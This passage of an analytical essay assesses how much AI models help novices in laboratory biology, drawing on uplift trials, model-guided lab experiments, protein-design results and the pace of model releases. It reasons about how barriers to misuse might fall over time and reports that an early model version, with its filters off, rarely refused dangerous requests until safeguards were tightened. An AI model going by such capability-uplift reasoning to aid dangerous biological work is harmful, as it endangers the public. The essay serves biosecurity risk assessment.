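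The retraining delay of 9 to 27 weeks would still be too long for a lesson that first appeared during those eight weeks. But thousands of people have already made most of the mistakes that novices make in a laboratory, and a developer may already have been training its next model to deal with them when the project began. For these mistakes, the person only has to wait for the next release, which is five weeks away on average.

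Test results are also delayed. The trial's results came out about 26 weeks after its last session. In a 2026 post for METR, one of its senior researchers notes that four leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and he proposes running one every six months. No results seem to be out yet from a comparable trial with 2026 models.

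### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

For now, the best evidence on newer models is a second look at the old trial. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for one task, joining pieces of DNA. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to work out which pieces fitted together and how to join them. A model should be good at this, because it only involves reading sequences.

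Sixty people with models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. But many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, especially when the question was badly written, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Retraining between versions can remove this kind of obstacle even if the model learns nothing during the project.

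If all 60 had started with a sound plan and the same share had succeeded, there would have been about 60 × 12/29 = 25 successes, twice the actual number. This is probably an overestimate, because people who chose the right pieces may also have done the lab work more carefully. Even at that rate, more than half of those with a sound plan would have failed.

Models help much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed the comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were getting less out of the models than they could. Laboratory work is harder to leave to a model alone.

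A new version isn't always better. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio found that the model was highly capable in biology but showed mixed changes from earlier versions. Someone stuck with GPT-6 Astra in November might have gained little by switching to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Five rounds of results

A person who follows a model's advice may misunderstand or ignore it, so to test whether a model can itself learn from laboratory results, researchers have had skilled people carry out its proposals exactly. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 tried to improve a standard, harmless method for copying DNA in bacteria. Scientists at the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio ran the experiments and uploaded the measurements, but did not suggest ideas.

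The method joins pieces of DNA and then puts the joined DNA into the cells. For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variants in each of five rounds, 44 in all, and received the best results before proposing the next batch. The best variant, from the fifth round, gave 2.6 times as many correct copies as the standard method. For getting DNA into the cells, GPT-5 proposed a single batch of 13 variants, the best of which gave a 36-fold improvement. The two changes together gave a 79-fold improvement.

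Most of the gain therefore came from the step in which the model received no feedback. Even in the joining step, feedback may have added little. In a separate comparison between a robot and human researchers, the best variant from the first round, which GPT-5 proposed before seeing any results, gave a 2.39-fold improvement when people carried it out. If the 2.39 and 2.6 figures are comparable, the later rounds added about 9% (2.6/2.39 = 1.09). This estimate is rough because OpenAI did not run the same number of variants without feedback.

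The feedback was also unreliable. The scientists measured each variant once in the first screening, and many of the best did less well when retested. A lucky result could go into the next prompt and lead the model to build on a method that was no better than average. OpenAI adds that its fixed instructions kept the model trying new ideas when it should have been refining good ones, so a better harness might have got more out of the same results.

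OpenAI and Red Queen Bio chose a method that gave results in one or two days, so five rounds needed only five to ten days of experiments. If each result had taken two weeks, five rounds would have taken ten weeks, about the gap between recent model releases. By then, a newer model's first batch of proposals might have been better than the old model's proposals after five rounds of learning.

Automation can shorten some of the wait. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that GPT-5 cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% when connected to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Only two of the 480 plates of experiments GPT-5 designed had basic flaws, according to The Decoder. But here too, the researchers had picked a case that was easy to measure. Scientific American says they chose a protein that glows green, which gives a quick and clear signal.

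Robots also don't make cells grow faster, and they still do some jobs worse than people. The robot in the Red Queen experiment reproduced most of the relative improvement but produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as human researchers.

### Many designs at once

Another way to deal with slow results is to test many ideas at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes tests of small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes from the target's structure. Specialised programs then supplied the sequences and picked which designs to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

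Of the 322 designs in the laboratory test, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, though in a separate test.

At a success rate of 10.9%, testing one design a week would take an average of nine weeks to find one that works. By the formula for repeated attempts, testing twenty at once would give a 90% chance of finding at least one in the first week, without any learning.

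The targets differed in difficulty, which that calculation ignores. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes on the five targets. If each target had about 64 designs, twenty designs would almost certainly include a success on the easiest target but would have only a 27% chance of including one on the hardest.

Claude did better in a larger test, but its results were uneven too. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that made and measured the proteins, reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (26.8%) bound their targets. No design bound to one of the 15 targets. Anthropic left out another 120 designs because the target protein clumped during testing and gave no usable measurement. Someone who could find out why the protein was clumping might have solved that problem, but more designs would not have.

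Testing in parallel suits protein design because a laboratory can make hundreds of candidates in the same way and measure each one separately. It suits a novice much less, because running twenty copies of a long procedure by hand takes twenty times the work, and if the plan is wrong, all twenty will fail. Binding is only an early step towards a useful protein, though, and a design that binds may still be unstable or have no effect.

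### A barrier that new versions can lower

Hands-on troubleshooting was still a barrier in 2025. About 95% of the people with AI models failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, although they had a fully equipped laboratory and no need to hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues had also split the work into separate tasks and left out getting the materials and setting up a laboratory. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect slow progress, which is that each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative, whereas a program that checks mathematics can test huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost.

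But the barrier need not stop a person who relies on a model for the thinking. The person already has eyes and hands, and gets better at using them with practice during the same weeks in which results accumulate in the model's context. Like the operators in the cyber campaigns, the person supplies what the model lacks. The common mistakes also stay the same for years, because no opponent changes the task in response. If a difficulty lasts ten years, the timescale model implies that retraining helps in 95% of encounters even with a 27-week delay.

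The second argument has become stronger since the trial, because wrong advice caused many of the failures and newer models give less of it. It is still a prediction, because nobody has published a test of whether better advice gets novices through the whole sequence. The trial is also a poor guide to how people with some training would do, since they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. They may gain less at each step, but they start much closer to being able to complete the sequence.

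Updates can also make a model less useful for harm. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters off, the model rarely refused one group of dangerous requests. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. OpenAI's revised model refused every request in that group. METR points out that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it controls if a later trial finds the model helps too much. It can't do this for an open model people have already downloaded. Someone months into a project with such a model would therefore keep that help, and could still switch to a better model when one came out.
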